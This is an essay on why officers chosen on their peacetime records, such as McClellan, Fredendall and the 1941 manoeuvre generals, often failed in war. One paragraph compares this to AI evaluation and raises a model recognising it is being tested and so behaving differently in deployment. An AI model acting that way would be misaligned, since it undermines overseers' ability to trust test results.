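# Commanders promoted in peacetime who failed when war began

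## What could a peacetime record show about a commander?

On 12 November 1942, four days after American troops landed in North Africa, General Dwight Eisenhower wrote to George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, about a subordinate, Lloyd Fredendall. Jerome Baldwin quotes the letter for Warfare History Network: "I bless the day you urged Fredendall upon me". In March 1943, after a German attack had beaten Fredendall's corps at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia, Eisenhower removed him from command.

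An army that goes to war after a long peace has to fill most of its senior posts with men who have never held such a post in battle. It chooses them by their peacetime records, meaning everything superiors knew of an officer before the war: his schooling, the written reports on him, his staff and training posts, and his performance in exercises. Some of the men it picks then fail in their first campaign. The best-known American cases are the Union generals of 1861 and 1862, the officers Marshall removed, Fredendall, and the submarine captains of 1942. Historians have disagreed about how much anyone could have known beforehand in each case.

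### From division to army

A US Army infantry division in the Second World War had about 15,000 men and a standard organization. *The Divisional Commander in the U.S. Army in World War II* (Rawson, 2011) describes the commander's job in Normandy as leading the division into battle and answering for the day-to-day execution of plans from higher headquarters.

A corps had no fixed size. Berlin (1989), in *U.S. Army World War II Corps Commanders*, studied the thirty-four men who led one in combat, and quotes one of them, Matthew Ridgway, who said a corps commander might have six divisions one day and one the next, on a front of a hundred miles or more. The corps commander left the details to his division commanders. He influenced the fighting by moving artillery, tanks and engineers between divisions, changing their objectives, and going in person to where he expected the hardest fighting. An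 army commander, who stood above several corps, could move divisions between them and had administrative duties that corps headquarters mostly did not.

With each promotion, a general sees less for himself, works more through other people, and waits longer to find out whether he was right. The Prussian officer Clausewitz, in *On War* (1832), thought the change was large enough that each rank needed its own talent. A hussar on patrol has to know the local paths, while the head of an army has to keep the roads, rivers and hills of a whole province in mind. Clausewitz also noticed that men who were very resolute in a junior rank often lost that resolve in a higher one. He thought this happened because they were used to acting on the spur of the moment. In the new post, such a man finds everything unfamiliar and sees the danger of a wrong decision, so he hesitates, and noticing his own hesitation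 makes him more timid.

If that is right, good work at one level is only moderate evidence of how an officer will perform at the next, and superiors can underrate him as well as overrate him. Lesley McNair, who oversaw the army's training, wrote of George Patton in October 1941 that a division was "probably his ceiling", but Patton went on to command two armies.

### What superiors had to go on

Below the rank of general, the American army between the wars promoted officers by seniority alone, whatever their merit, according to Watson (1950) in *Officer Selection, Promotion, and Rejection*. Officers who had joined during the First World War made up almost a third of the regular officer corps, and they held up promotion for one another and for everyone below them. In 1940 more than 1,000 men with the age and service of a lieutenant colonel were still captains. Even command of the four field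 armies, which then existed mostly on paper, had gone automatically to the senior general in each area, so a few months' extra service could decide who held it.

Because the army removed few of its weaker officers, a colonel's rank and seniority were reliable evidence only of long service. Between 1936 and 1940 it removed 37 regulars as unfit, from a corps of about 14,000. Time's *National Defense* (1941) said that many dullards among the regulars had been promoted by "keeping out of trouble".

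The army tried to record merit. Twice a year a superior wrote an efficiency report on each officer, rating him from "superior" to "below satisfactory" and naming the highest command he thought the officer could hold in peace and in war. Clerks turned the ratings into numbers and averaged the last ten. According to Rawson, an officer who averaged above 6.5 could expect promotion ahead of his contemporaries, and one below 4.5 could expect discipline or reclassification. Some of the reports were shrewd. In 1930 Marshall wrote of Major Omar Bradley, who would finish the war commanding an army group, "give him a job and forget about it", and judged him fit to command a regiment in peace and a division in war.

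Raters were too generous. When a senator pressed the case for one lieutenant colonel in January 1942, Marshall replied that nearly 65 per cent of the officers in the man's branch had "superior" ratings. A board choosing new colonels in 1941 passed over 56 officers who had held that rating for ten years, which suggests that it no longer considered the top grade informative. The problem was worse in the National Guard, the part-time state forces, where a staff officer warned McNair that commanders filled in the forms with little effort and went easy on lifelong friends. One proposal on Marshall's staff was to evaluate the raters too.

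Even better raters could only have judged an officer in the job he held. In 1925 a regimental commander at Nogales, Arizona, called Alvan Gillem the best battalion commander he had ever known, which is good evidence of how Gillem ran a battalion there. Gillem later led a corps in Europe, but nobody could have tested him in that role in the 1920s, because the army of 1926 had fewer than 135,000 officers and men. Of the thirty-four future corps commanders whom Berlin followed, only three commanded a division in the United States before the war. Twenty-five spent more than ten of the interwar years as students or teachers. Bradley spent the whole period on teaching and staff duty and commanded no troops.

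Nearly all the thirty-four passed through the Command and General Staff School at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which taught tactics by setting practical problems. Doing well there showed that an officer could analyse a position and had learned the vocabulary and procedures that graduates shared, but a mistake risked nothing worse than a bad mark. Since almost everyone attended, attendance could not distinguish future successes from future failures. Class rank at the military academy at West Point was no help either. Of the twenty-three graduates in Berlin's group, seven had finished in the top third of their class and seven in the bottom third. Staff posts in Washington were a fair test of planning and hard work, but they did not test an officer's ability to make command decisions, because staff officers only advised the person who made them.

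Manoeuvres were the peacetime test closest to war. Large formations moved against each other without live fire, and umpires ruled on the results. The American manoeuvres of 1941 involved about half a million soldiers (Carlson, 2020, *'The Marshall System' in World War II, Myth and Reality*). Unlike classroom work, manoeuvres also gave a commander an opponent who made his own plans. In Louisiana, an army that included Patton's tanks lost quickly to an imaginative defence. When the sides changed roles, Patton took his division on a 400-mile march around the enemy's flank and his side won, according to Defense Media Network's *The Last and Largest Wargame Before World War II the Louisiana Maneuvers*.

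During an exercise, a superior could see whether a general kept his columns moving and thought clearly, and the army gave double weight to the efficiency reports that followed. But umpires determined casualties by written rules. The U.S. Army General Headquarters' *GHQ Umpire Manual* (1941) instructed them to consider the use of cover and the placement of vehicles when they assessed losses, and the men they ruled dead returned for the next exercise.

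It is also unclear how far the manoeuvres decided who got which command. HistoryNet describes them as primarily a test of training, organisation and technique. Carlson reports that Christopher Gabel, the manoeuvres' historian, thought Marshall had almost certainly picked his key commanders beforehand. Rawson, by contrast, lists ten future Normandy commanders whose careers advanced after the exercises, but he concedes that he cannot always tell whether an officer was promoted on merit or to fill a vacancy.

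The remaining source was what senior officers knew of one another at first hand. Marshall was assistant commandant of the Infantry School at Fort Benning, Georgia, from 1927 to 1932, and he later drew on the men he had watched there. Berlin found a personal connection to Marshall, McNair or Eisenhower in twenty-one of his thirty-four cases. Marshall wanted "leadership, force, and vigor", which Carlson notes are hard to discern in peacetime, but a colleague of several years had a better chance of spotting them than someone reading the average ratings on an officer's forms. Still, a colleague saw an officer only in particular circumstances. In 1941 McNair admired Fredendall for his readiness to replace weak division commanders, which is a virtue in a general but has little bearing on where he will place his troops. Senior officers could also misremember. James Van Fleet, who ended the war commanding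 a corps, was still a colonel on D-Day because, according to HistoryNet, Marshall had confused him with an officer of similar name on his blacklist.

### What war adds

Clausewitz used the word friction for whatever separates real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult", he wrote in the seventh chapter of his first book. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before night on a good road. At the next station there are no fresh horses, then the country turns hilly, the road is bad, and it gets dark. Each mishap is ordinary, but together they ruin the plan. An army faces more of them because a battalion consists of individuals, and even the least important can hold it up. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

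In war, information is unreliable as well as late. Clausewitz estimated that three-quarters of what a commander must base his actions on is hidden in uncertainty. He also saw that more news could leave a general less sure, because it arrives in pieces while the plan is already in motion. A wartime enemy causes some of the confusion by hiding, deceiving, and changing his methods once he has learned his opponent's habits. The opposing general in Louisiana wanted to win, but he was an American officer bound by the same umpires.

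War also strains the commander himself. He faces less personal danger as he rises, but Clausewitz argued that his army becomes a heavier burden. While the troops are fresh and confident, they need little from him. Once they are exhausted and losing men, they begin to resist, and he has to supply the will they no longer have while seeing the deaths his orders have caused. Physical fatigue makes this harder. Marshall told a congressional committee in 1940 that leadership in the field depended on "one's legs and stomach and nervous system", and that in the First World War he had seen more field officers lose their posts for physical reasons than for any other cause.

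Major General Ernest Dawley lost command of his corps after the landing at Salerno in September 1943. Eisenhower wrote to Marshall that Dawley was "a splendid character, earnest, faithful and well informed", but could not command in battle "when the going is rough". Dawley's superiors could have observed those virtues in peacetime, but they had far less chance to observe the weakness.

Exercises might have exposed a commander's unfitness for war, though Clausewitz, in his eighth chapter, calls them "a weak substitute" for experience of it. He adds that they are strong compared with mere drill. He wanted planners to build friction into them so that leaders had to use judgement and resolution, since a soldier who has met a shock even once is already half acquainted with it. He was writing about training, however, and an exercise may harden a whole army without identifying the general who will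 crack. More friction should make an exercise better at both.

Elsewhere he says flatly that friction "can never be learnt theoretically". Taken strictly, that would make choosing an untried general close to guesswork. Bradley's record fits that reading poorly. He had seen no combat before he took over a corps in North Africa in April 1943, yet Berlin judges that he performed brilliantly.

### What counts as a failure of prediction

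A general's superiors failed to predict his performance, in the strict sense, only if they chose him on his peacetime record, he commanded badly, and a better candidate was available whom they could have identified at the time. A defeat alone therefore does not show that they misjudged him.

This excludes many removals. Between June and November 1941 the army forced 195 regular officers off its active list, nearly all of them majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. Under its policy, the reviewing board had to consider "today's performance" and disregard a long and successful career. Those men had become unfit for their posts before the army saw combat, so no battle tested a forecast about them. Other removals were due to illness. Patton had ranked Gilbert Cook first among the ten untried corps commanders he knew, but Cook gave up his corps at his own request in August 1944 because a circulatory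 disease kept him from getting around. Berlin counts seven reliefs among his thirty-four, and ill health was the sole cause of two and a partial cause of two more.

A general who loses to a much stronger enemy is also excluded if any likely replacement would have lost too. So is one who fails after earlier success in war, because by then his superiors had better evidence than his peacetime record and were presumably using it. Fredendall is an imperfect example because Eisenhower's letter of praise followed the landing at Oran, which Fredendall commanded, though that was only four days of war.

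The remaining cases are open to dispute. Eisenhower put Bradley at the top of a list of generals ranked by the value of their wartime services, but Carlson includes him among six American commanders who failed. Berlin quotes an official history that traces superiors' doubts about Dawley partly to the inevitable confusion of a beachhead and to his failure to impress high-ranking visitors, which does not prove that he fought the battle badly.

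It is harder still to show that a better choice existed and that superiors could have known it. There were alternatives on paper, since McNair had sent Marshall twenty-four names for division command in July 1941. But to show that one of them was knowably better than the man appointed, a historian needs evidence that superiors had, or could have had, when they decided. A replacement's later success is not enough, because he may have inherited more experienced troops or an easier task.

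People now ask the same question about AI systems. A developer evaluates a model by testing it before release or apart from real use, then deploys it to do real work on the basis of the results, sometimes with little supervision. Anyone who relies on the model is inferring from its good conduct in tests how it will act where mistakes do more harm, situations are less familiar, and other people may be trying to mislead it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, just as every general in Louisiana knew that the umpires were watching.

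## Why did so many Union generals fail in 1861 and 1862?

In December 1860, four months before the American Civil War began, the US Army had 16,367 officers and men. Three of its four generals had fought in the War of 1812. Its nineteen regimental colonels averaged sixty-three years old, and the oldest was eighty. The army promoted by seniority, as it still would between the world wars, and had no retirement scheme, so old officers stayed. Officers took an average of thirty-seven years to reach colonel in the infantry and forty-four in the artillery.

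Few of these officers had recently seen a whole regiment in one place. Brewminate's *The Civil War North and South in 1861* places 183 of the army's 198 line companies at 79 isolated posts in the western territories. General John Wool, who was responsible for every state east of the Mississippi, had 929 regular soldiers. According to the discussion thread *Pre-Civil-War large field command experience*, the largest expedition since the Mexican War had been Albert Sidney Johnston's march against the Mormons in Utah.

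The Mexican War of 1846–48 was the one recent exception. Robert E. Lee, George McClellan and Ulysses Grant all served in General Winfield Scott's campaign against Mexico City. But Scott had only about 11,000 men, according to Hsieh's *Antebellum Military Education of Civil War Leaders*, and the future army commanders were junior officers or members of his staff, so the campaign did not prepare them to run a larger army. Neither did West Point, which taught a great deal of engineering and the tactics of units up to a regiment, but spent only eight days on strategy, at the end of the course.

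In July 1861 the Union sent about 35,000 men into its first big battle. By the following spring its main army had 120,000, more than ten times as many as Winfield Scott had led in Mexico.

### McDowell, Halleck and Buell

Irvin McDowell, the Union commander in that first battle, was a 42-year-old career officer who had served on Scott's staff. His peers thought well of him, but he had never led a large body of men in combat, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *An End to Innocence*. Teaching American History's *Committed to War* adds that nobody else in either army had commanded so many men either.

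Politicians wanted an advance, so McDowell marched on 16 July with troops who had barely trained. He planned to attack the Confederates along Bull Run, a creek near Manassas in Virginia, while part of his army went round their flank. The plan was reasonable, and on the morning of 21 July it was working. Then Confederate reinforcements arrived by rail, the Union attack collapsed, and the retreat to Washington turned into a rout. McDowell had asked inexperienced regiments to make a complicated march and then attack, while the Confederates mostly had to hold their positions. His defeat is poor evidence that his superiors had misjudged him, since they had nobody with more experience of that kind of command.

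Henry Halleck looked like a safer choice. He had finished third in his West Point class and written a well-known book on military theory, and the army called him "Old Brains". As the senior commander in the West, he oversaw a series of victories in early 1862, though Grant won the most important of them. That spring Halleck led more than 100,000 men in the field himself. He took most of May to advance about twenty miles to the railway town of Corinth, Mississippi, digging in as he went, and the Confederates left before he could trap them. Lincoln made him general-in-chief in July.

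Don Carlos Buell spent much of the 1850s doing administrative work in the adjutant general's department. He built a well-drilled army in Kentucky and brought it to Grant's aid on the second day at Shiloh. In October 1862 he fought the Confederates at Perryville and then let them march out of Kentucky, and Lincoln removed him. Buell and Halleck were both competent at what the peacetime army had asked of them, and their slowness showed only when they had to pursue an enemy.

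### McClellan's record in July 1861

On paper, George McClellan was the best of the Union's younger officers. He entered West Point at fifteen and graduated second of fifty-nine in 1846, which got him into the Corps of Engineers, the army's most prestigious branch. In Mexico he earned brevets, honorary promotions for gallantry. According to Grimsley's *George Brinton McClellan*, Scott considered him and Lee the two most gifted officers in the army. In 1855 the War Department sent him to Europe on a three-man commission to observe the Crimean War. He saw the siege of Sevastopol, wrote the section of the commission's report on how Europe's armies were organised, and proposed a cavalry saddle that the army used until it stopped using horses. He resigned in 1857, became chief engineer and vice president of one railway and then president of another, and by 1860 was earning $10,000 a year, about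 $350,000 in today's money.

Connections explain some of this. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *George B. McClellan (1826–1885)*, McClellan's father, a Philadelphia doctor, used friends in the Whig Party to get him into West Point, and Scott was another of those friends. But influence doesn't explain how McClellan finished second in a class of fifty-nine.

Lincoln chose McClellan for an early victory as well as for this record, a fact often left out when people use him as the model of the peacetime star who failed. In the spring of 1861 McClellan organised Ohio's volunteers and led them into western Virginia. On 11 July his force of 7,000 beat 1,300 Confederates at Rich Mountain and captured almost half of them, which helped to secure what became the state of West Virginia. The Union army lost at Bull Run ten days after Rich Mountain, and the next morning Washington sent for McClellan,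 the only Union general who had won a victory.

McClellan's victory at Rich Mountain was weak evidence that he could command a large army. He outnumbered the defenders by more than five to one, and it is not clear that he deserved the credit. Encyclopedia Virginia gives it to his subordinate William Rosecrans, whose men did the fighting. Grimsley thinks McClellan's political enemies exaggerated that charge, but calls McClellan's announcement that he had "annihilated two armies" ludicrous. One of those armies had only been in a minor skirmish.

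In *Lincoln and McClellan*, Rable finds that McClellan, then thirty-four, was already showing caution, an obsession with detail and hesitation at the moment of crisis during the campaign. Contemporaries hardly noticed these warning signs. The *Chicago Tribune*, a Republican paper with no political reason to flatter a Democrat, told its readers, "He will commit no mistakes."

McClellan was a superb organiser, as anyone who had read his file in 1860 would have expected. Over the autumn and winter he turned a beaten force and a mass of new recruits into the Army of the Potomac. He trained, equipped and looked after the men, and they adored him. Even his harshest critics grant him this. But nothing he had done before the war had tested how he would judge an enemy he could not see.

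### The enemy he could not see

McClellan took command at Washington on 26 July 1861. On 8 August he wrote to Scott and Lincoln that the Confederates had at least 100,000 men in front of him and might attack at any moment. The historian Stephen Sears, in The Civil War Monitor's *An Unholy Alliance*, traces the alarm to a man who claimed to be a Confederate deserter, although the source of the exact figure is uncertain. Scott was angry. Union intelligence had put the enemy at about 35,000 at Bull Run, and he knew their numbers could not have nearly tripled in the eighteen days since. McClellan withdrew the letter but kept his estimate, and by mid-September he had raised it to 170,000.

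| Date | Estimate of Confederate strength | Evidence of actual strength |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August 1861 | At least 100,000 (McClellan) | About 35,000 at Bull Run eighteen days earlier (Sears) |
| 4 October 1861 | 98,400 in all Virginia (Pinkerton) | Nearer 65,000 (OLLI at George Mason University) |
| 31 October 1861 | At least 150,000 on the Potomac (McClellan) | 41,100 in the Confederates' own returns (Sears) |
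| 7 April 1862, Yorktown | Probably more than 100,000 (McClellan) | About half of McClellan's own force (Sears) |
| 25 June 1862, Seven Days | 200,000 (McClellan) | Roughly equal to McClellan's army (Sears) |
| 17 September 1862, Antietam | More than his own 87,000 (McClellan) | At most 40,000 (Grimsley) |

People have often blamed Allan Pinkerton, the Chicago detective who had worked for McClellan in his railway days and whom McClellan now hired to run his intelligence. Pinkerton's methods were certainly bad. His men questioned deserters, prisoners and refugees, many of whom exaggerated to please them. He counted the regiments they mentioned, added some for regiments he had not identified, and multiplied by an arbitrary average strength. According to lecture notes from OLLI at George Mason University, an adult-education programme, he worked apart from the rest of headquarters, so he never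 saw the reports from the signal stations and observation balloons. In March 1862 he stopped counting regiments and instead added up rough estimates for each Confederate post. His total was 150,000, the same figure that McClellan had announced in October.

McClellan was already overestimating Confederate numbers two months before Pinkerton's first detailed report, dated 4 October 1861, and that report gave a lower figure than McClellan's own. Sears concludes that Pinkerton, McClellan's detective, mostly told him what he already believed. Sears also thinks McClellan was sincere, because he gave his wife similar numbers in private. Grimsley notes that other people who looked at the evidence came much closer to the truth, and suspects that McClellan accepted Pinkerton's figures because he wanted to.

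In March 1862 the Confederates abandoned their camps at Centreville, near Manassas. Union visitors could see that the camps had never held anything like 150,000 men, but McClellan did not revise his estimate of the enemy's strength. He shipped his army to the Virginia Peninsula, between the York and James rivers, to approach Richmond from the south-east. At Yorktown a prisoner told one of Pinkerton's men that the Confederates had 40,000 troops and expected 100,000 within days. McClellan gave up on an immediate attack and began a siege that lasted a month. Joseph Johnston, the Confederate commander, wrote to Lee that "no one but McClellan could have hesitated to attack."

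Johnston fell wounded at Seven Pines on 31 May, and Lee took his place. Between 25 June and 1 July Lee attacked repeatedly in the Seven Days' Battles and drove McClellan away from Richmond to the James. McClellan blamed the government in Washington. In August the government withdrew the army and put most of it under John Pope, whom Lee beat at Second Bull Run at the end of the month. Lincoln then gave McClellan the command back, over the violent objections of much of his cabinet.

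On 13 September 1862 a Union corporal near Frederick, Maryland, found a copy of Lee's orders wrapped around three cigars. The orders showed McClellan that Lee had divided his army. According to Allen, in *Intelligence in the Civil War*, McClellan wasted the discovery by reacting slowly. Encyclopedia Virginia says he pushed west quickly and won at South Mountain the next day, but both accounts agree that he did not catch Lee's army while it was divided. At Antietam on 17 September he attacked cautiously and in stages, believing that Lee's army was larger than his own, when it was less than half the size. It was the bloodiest day in American military history, and afterwards Lee got his army back across the Potomac. Lincoln waited until the autumn elections were over and removed McClellan on 5 November.

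### The case for McClellan

Rable lists Warren Hassler, Joseph Harsh and Ethan Rafuse among McClellan's serious defenders, but McClellan's critics are far more numerous and more famous. Rable remarks that McClellan had the misfortune to quarrel with a president who became a martyr. Lincoln's former secretaries wrote much of the early history, and one of them, John Hay, told the other that they had to seem fair to McClellan "while we are destroying him".

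The defence of McClellan is strong on the Peninsula. He had planned the campaign around a certain number of men. Lincoln sent a division of 10,000 elsewhere for political reasons and then, while McClellan was landing his troops, held back McDowell's corps of 40,000 to protect Washington. McClellan also expected the Confederates to bring every available soldier in the region back to defend Richmond, and by late June they had largely done so. *Historians as numerologists* (2006), a blog essay, argues that McClellan faced a larger army in every battle of the campaign, by the tallies of William Fox and Thomas Livermore, two early compilers of Civil War statistics. It also cites Johnston's reckoning that Lee had 126,000 men in the Seven Days. Historians count differently, and Allen puts 80,000 Confederates against 100,000 Union troops at one point in the campaign. But if the armies were anywhere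 near equal, McClellan was right not to expect an easy victory. He was still wrong to put the Confederates at 200,000, which is far above even Johnston's figure, the highest of these.

McClellan was also cautious because he thought great bloodshed would make it harder to reconcile North and South, and he wanted to beat the Confederacy without attacking its civilians or slavery. Rafuse, whom Encyclopedia Virginia quotes, sees good sense in his "emphasis on logistics, sieges, and carefully executed maneuvers". Sears, in the same article, calls McClellan's sensitivity about casualties "admirable in most of life's pursuits but crippling when making war". They disagree partly about what kind of war he should have been fighting.

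McClellan's defenders can also point to Maryland. Within two weeks of regaining a disorganised army, he marched it seventy miles, attacked Lee twice, and forced him to leave the state. The attacks took some nerve, because McClellan believed Lee's army was stronger than his own. After the war Lee reportedly named McClellan as the ablest Union general he had faced, though the story rests on an undated memorandum by a relative.

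Francis Palfrey, a Massachusetts veteran who wrote in 1882, thought McClellan the best commander the Army of the Potomac ever had, and argued that he had faced the Confederates at their strongest. Few historians would go that far. Palfrey's defence does show that McClellan was a better general than his reputation suggests and that Lincoln made his job harder. But it does little to excuse his overestimates of Confederate strength. In August 1861 he held on to a figure that Scott could refute with simple arithmetic, and at Antietam the same mistake probably lost him the chance to destroy Lee's army. He repeated the error for over a year despite good evidence, which is hard to blame on inexperience or Lincoln.

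### Grant and Sherman

In 1860 no sensible board would have ranked Ulysses Grant near McClellan. He finished twenty-first of thirty-nine at West Point. He fought very well in Mexico, but he could not settle into peacetime garrison life and resigned in 1854. He failed at farming and selling real estate, and when the war came he was a clerk in his family's leather shop in Galena, Illinois. Other officers knew this history, including the rumours about drink, and Hsieh notes that their knowledge of it held Grant back early in the war. After Grant captured Fort Donelson in February 1862, the first great Union victory, Halleck passed a rumour on to Washington that Grant had gone back to his "former bad habits", and briefly took him out of the field.

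In hindsight, Grant's record had some promise. He had been brave and level-headed in Mexico, and had served as a regimental quartermaster, which HistoryNet credits with teaching him how to supply an army. But many other captains had been brave in Mexico, and many had been quartermasters. Hsieh says that Grant's record "held little hint of his real greatness", while Lee's accurately predicted his later success. Scott had picked Lee and one other man as the best in the army, and he was right about Lee.

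William Sherman finished sixth in his class and had a better record than Grant, except for a large gap during the Mexican War, when the army sent him to California and he saw no fighting. He resigned in 1853, had little success in banking and law, and was running a military academy in Louisiana when the state seceded. He led a brigade at Bull Run and by October 1861 commanded Union forces in Kentucky.

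In Kentucky, Sherman convinced himself that he faced overwhelming numbers, much as McClellan was doing in Washington in the same weeks. He told the secretary of war that he needed 60,000 men to clear the state and 200,000 to finish the war in the region. Newspapers reported that he was insane. In November he gave up the command at his own request, and Buell replaced him. Sherman went home to rest, returned to lesser duties, and commanded a division under Grant at Shiloh in April 1862. In September 1864, as commander of three armies, he captured Atlanta.

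If Sherman's career had ended in November 1861, he would be a standard example of an officer who cracked under his first big responsibility. He and McClellan both overestimated the enemy's numbers that autumn. Sherman recovered in a smaller job under a superior who trusted him, so the mistake did not prove that an officer could never command. McClellan stayed in his large command and kept overestimating the enemy.

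Grant thought this was the important difference. He called McClellan "one of the mysteries of the war", but Rable quotes a less familiar passage in which Grant defends him. Grant pointed out that McClellan was young and had to deal with a new army, a new kind of war and a restless Congress. If McClellan had "fought his way along and up", as Sherman had, Grant saw no reason he would not have done as well as the other generals.

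It is also hard to name someone Lincoln should have appointed instead of McClellan in July 1861. Lee had turned down a Union command and gone with Virginia. Grant was the newly appointed colonel of an Illinois regiment, and Sherman had commanded a brigade in one lost battle. McClellan's later conduct deserves much of the criticism it gets, but his appointment was a defensible choice from a poor list. Lincoln's decision to give him the army again in September 1862 should be assessed separately, because Lincoln then had a year of war to judge him by. According to Encyclopedia Virginia, Lincoln and Halleck saw no alternative.

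### Burnside and Hooker

The next two commanders of the Army of the Potomac had done what Grant recommended. Ambrose Burnside finished eighteenth of thirty-eight at West Point. By 1858 a business failure had left him without money, and McClellan found him a railway job. In early 1862 he led a successful expedition that captured Roanoke Island and New Bern on the North Carolina coast. He was less successful at Antietam, where he commanded one wing of the army. He twice refused command of the whole army, partly out of loyalty to McClellan and partly because he doubted he was up to it. Orders giving him the command anyway arrived on the evening of 7 November, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Battle of Fredericksburg*.

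Burnside rightly thought himself unfit to command the army, but Lincoln appointed him anyway. Five weeks later he attacked Lee at Fredericksburg, sending brigade after brigade uphill across open ground against infantry behind a stone wall. He lost more than 12,000 men, over twice Lee's losses.

Joseph Hooker replaced Ambrose Burnside in January 1863. Hooker had fought hard as a division commander on the Peninsula and a corps commander at Antietam. He was also a good organiser, and set up a proper intelligence bureau that closely estimated Lee's strength. In May, with about twice Lee's numbers, he marched round Lee's flank near Chancellorsville and put him in serious danger. Hooker then halted and went on the defensive. Lee divided his smaller army, attacked, and won. Hooker knew roughly how many men Lee had and still lost the initiative, and perhaps his nerve, so McClellan would not necessarily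 have won with better intelligence.

Neither Burnside nor Hooker was a peacetime favourite. Hooker ranked twenty-ninth of fifty in his class, and Burnside was about average in his. Lincoln chose them because they had done well earlier in the war, one level down or in a smaller theatre. They may have failed partly because they were promoted beyond the level at which they had proved themselves, but they also had to fight Lee, as did every commander of the main Union army in Virginia from June 1862. Grant and Sherman made their names in the West, against Confederates who were mostly less able. When Grant came east in 1864, he too suffered terrible losses against Lee, though he had more men and, unlike his predecessors, kept advancing after a bad battle. It is impossible to know how Burnside would have done against the opponents Grant faced in 1862.

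### The same army on both sides

If the peacetime army produced poor commanders, the Confederacy should have suffered too. About a fifth of the army's officers resigned in 1861 to join the Confederacy, and Hsieh finds that veterans of the old army made up roughly two-thirds of the senior generals on each side. Lee, Johnston and Beauregard had the same schooling as their opponents, the same long wait for promotion and the same lack of practice with large armies.

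The Confederacy also had generals who failed. Braxton Bragg finished fifth of fifty at West Point and became one of the Confederacy's least successful army commanders. John Bell Hood was an excellent division commander but wrecked an army in Tennessee in 1864. Even Lee failed in his first campaign, in the mountains of western Virginia in the autumn of 1861. That October, their war records alone would have put McClellan, who had won at Rich Mountain, ahead of Lee.

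The historian T. Harry Williams counted the sixty biggest battles of the war and found that West Point graduates commanded both armies in fifty-five of them. A graduate had to lose each of those fifty-five battles unless it was a draw, so the long list of defeated West Pointers is weak evidence against the academy or the promotion system. The commanders' common background can help explain why early battles were clumsy on both sides, but not why the Union did worse in Virginia.

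### Politics and promotion

Politics explains some of the failures. The Union needed the support of Democrats, immigrants and state governors, and it appointed generals to win that support. Of the 583 men who had been Union generals by the end of the war, only 217 were West Point graduates. Many of the others had no earlier military record from which to predict how they would perform. Political pressure also made McDowell advance before his men were ready, and McClellan's party loyalties made each delay look like sympathy for the South.

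Lincoln's appointment of corps commanders in March 1862 is the clearest case of interference in the selection of generals. McClellan had twelve divisions, and he wanted to see how his generals performed in the field before he grouped the divisions into corps and chose their commanders. This was sensible, especially in an army with no wartime record to go by. Lincoln, who had lost patience with him, ordered the corps formed at once and named the commanders himself: McDowell, Edwin Sumner, Samuel Heintzelman and Erasmus Keyes. All four were among the army's most senior generals, and three of them had opposed McClellan's plan of campaign. McClellan therefore went to the Peninsula with corps commanders he had not chosen, none of whom had led a corps before.

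### West Point rank and success in war

Only a larger comparison can show whether academic success made officers worse generals. McClellan finished second in his class and Grant finished in the middle of his, which suggests that it did, but Lee also finished second.

In The Civil War Monitor's *A West Point Fantasy Draft*, Scott Hippensteel, a geologist who writes about military history, scores Civil War generals by their class rank at West Point. He divides a graduate's rank by the size of his class, subtracts the result from 1.01 and multiplies by 100. Scores range from 1 for the bottom man in any class to nearly 100 for the top man in a large one. McClellan gets 97.6, Lee 96.7, Burnside 53.6, Grant 47.2 and Hooker 43.0. James Longstreet, perhaps the best corps commander in Lee's army, finished fifty-fourth of fifty-six and gets 4.6.

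Hippensteel then compares these scores with the results of a game the magazine played in 2018. Five historians picked imaginary armies from the generals of the war, and three more graded each pick out of ten. The three officers with the highest grades, Grant, Longstreet and the artilleryman Henry Hunt, average 30.5 on class rank. Three officers at the bottom, George Meade, James Wilson and George Custer, average 51.5. Among all the officers for whom he gives both figures, the correlation between grade and class rank is close to zero.

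This comparison is weaker evidence against West Point than it looks. Two other officers had the same grade as Meade, so the bottom three could have been different men. The grades also measure reputation a century and a half later. The bigger problem is that the historians were picking the best generals they could think of, so most of the men who failed are missing, including McClellan, Burnside, Hooker and Bragg. A comparison of successful generals can't show whether good students were less likely to fail badly. Class rank also affected careers, because the academy sent its top graduates to the engineers, where they built forts and lighthouses, while most of the rest went to regiments and led soldiers.

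White (2023) has assembled a much larger body of data on West Point graduates, but uses it to study who fought in the war and for which side. Nobody can answer the question about performance from either study. Answering it would require data on every graduate who held a given level of command, including those historians tend to overlook, and a measure of each man's performance that accounted for the size of his army and the quality of his opponent.

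## Whom did George Marshall remove, and on what evidence?

George Marshall became chief of staff of the US Army on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. His army did not have to fight for more than two years, and he spent much of that time removing officers he expected to fail. Lincoln, by contrast, had found out which of his generals could command by sending them into battle.

Marshall's removals came in three stages and rested on different kinds of evidence, though writers often describe them as a single purge. In 1941 the army forced out nearly 200 regular officers, most of them lieutenant colonels, because they were no longer up to their jobs. After the big manoeuvres of that year, most of the generals who had led the opposing forces never got a command in combat. Once the fighting started, Marshall and his theatre commanders dismissed generals who seemed to be losing their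 battles or their nerve, and these were the only removals based on how a man had behaved in war.

### The board of 1941

Officers called the First World War men who blocked the promotion list the "hump". There were about 4,200 of them, all within a few years of one another in age. According to *Officer Selection, Promotion, and Rejection*, by 1940 they included every major in the army, the 400 most junior lieutenant colonels and the 900 most senior captains. Marshall had spent years stuck behind an earlier hump, left over from the Spanish-American War. In the Marshall Foundation's *The Power to Lead* (2014), a chapter of his biography of Marshall, Forrest Pogue thinks this experience shaped Marshall's testimony to Congress. Marshall also argued on practical grounds that men who spent most of their careers in junior ranks got little practice in handling large numbers of troops, and that in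 an emergency the army would suddenly put them in charge of large units.

The law made it hard to remove weak officers. The army first had to place a regular officer in "Class B", meaning unfit for active duty, and his case then went through five boards, the secretary of war and the president. This took six to eighteen months, and Marshall told Congress that pressure on the officer's behalf could delay the final approval by another six months. From 1936 to 1940 the army put 61 officers in Class B, restored 24 to duty and removed the other 37, or about seven a year.

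In August 1940 Marshall's personnel staff proposed replacing the existing system with one board of generals, which could stop an officer's promotion for any reason it thought good enough. Marshall told a congressional committee that in normal times an army could carry its weaker officers "without fatal consequences", but not while thousands of recruits were learning from their example. Congress passed the law on 29 July 1941. Malin Craig, Marshall's predecessor as chief of staff, returned from retirement to lead the board of six retired officers, soon nicknamed the "plucking board".

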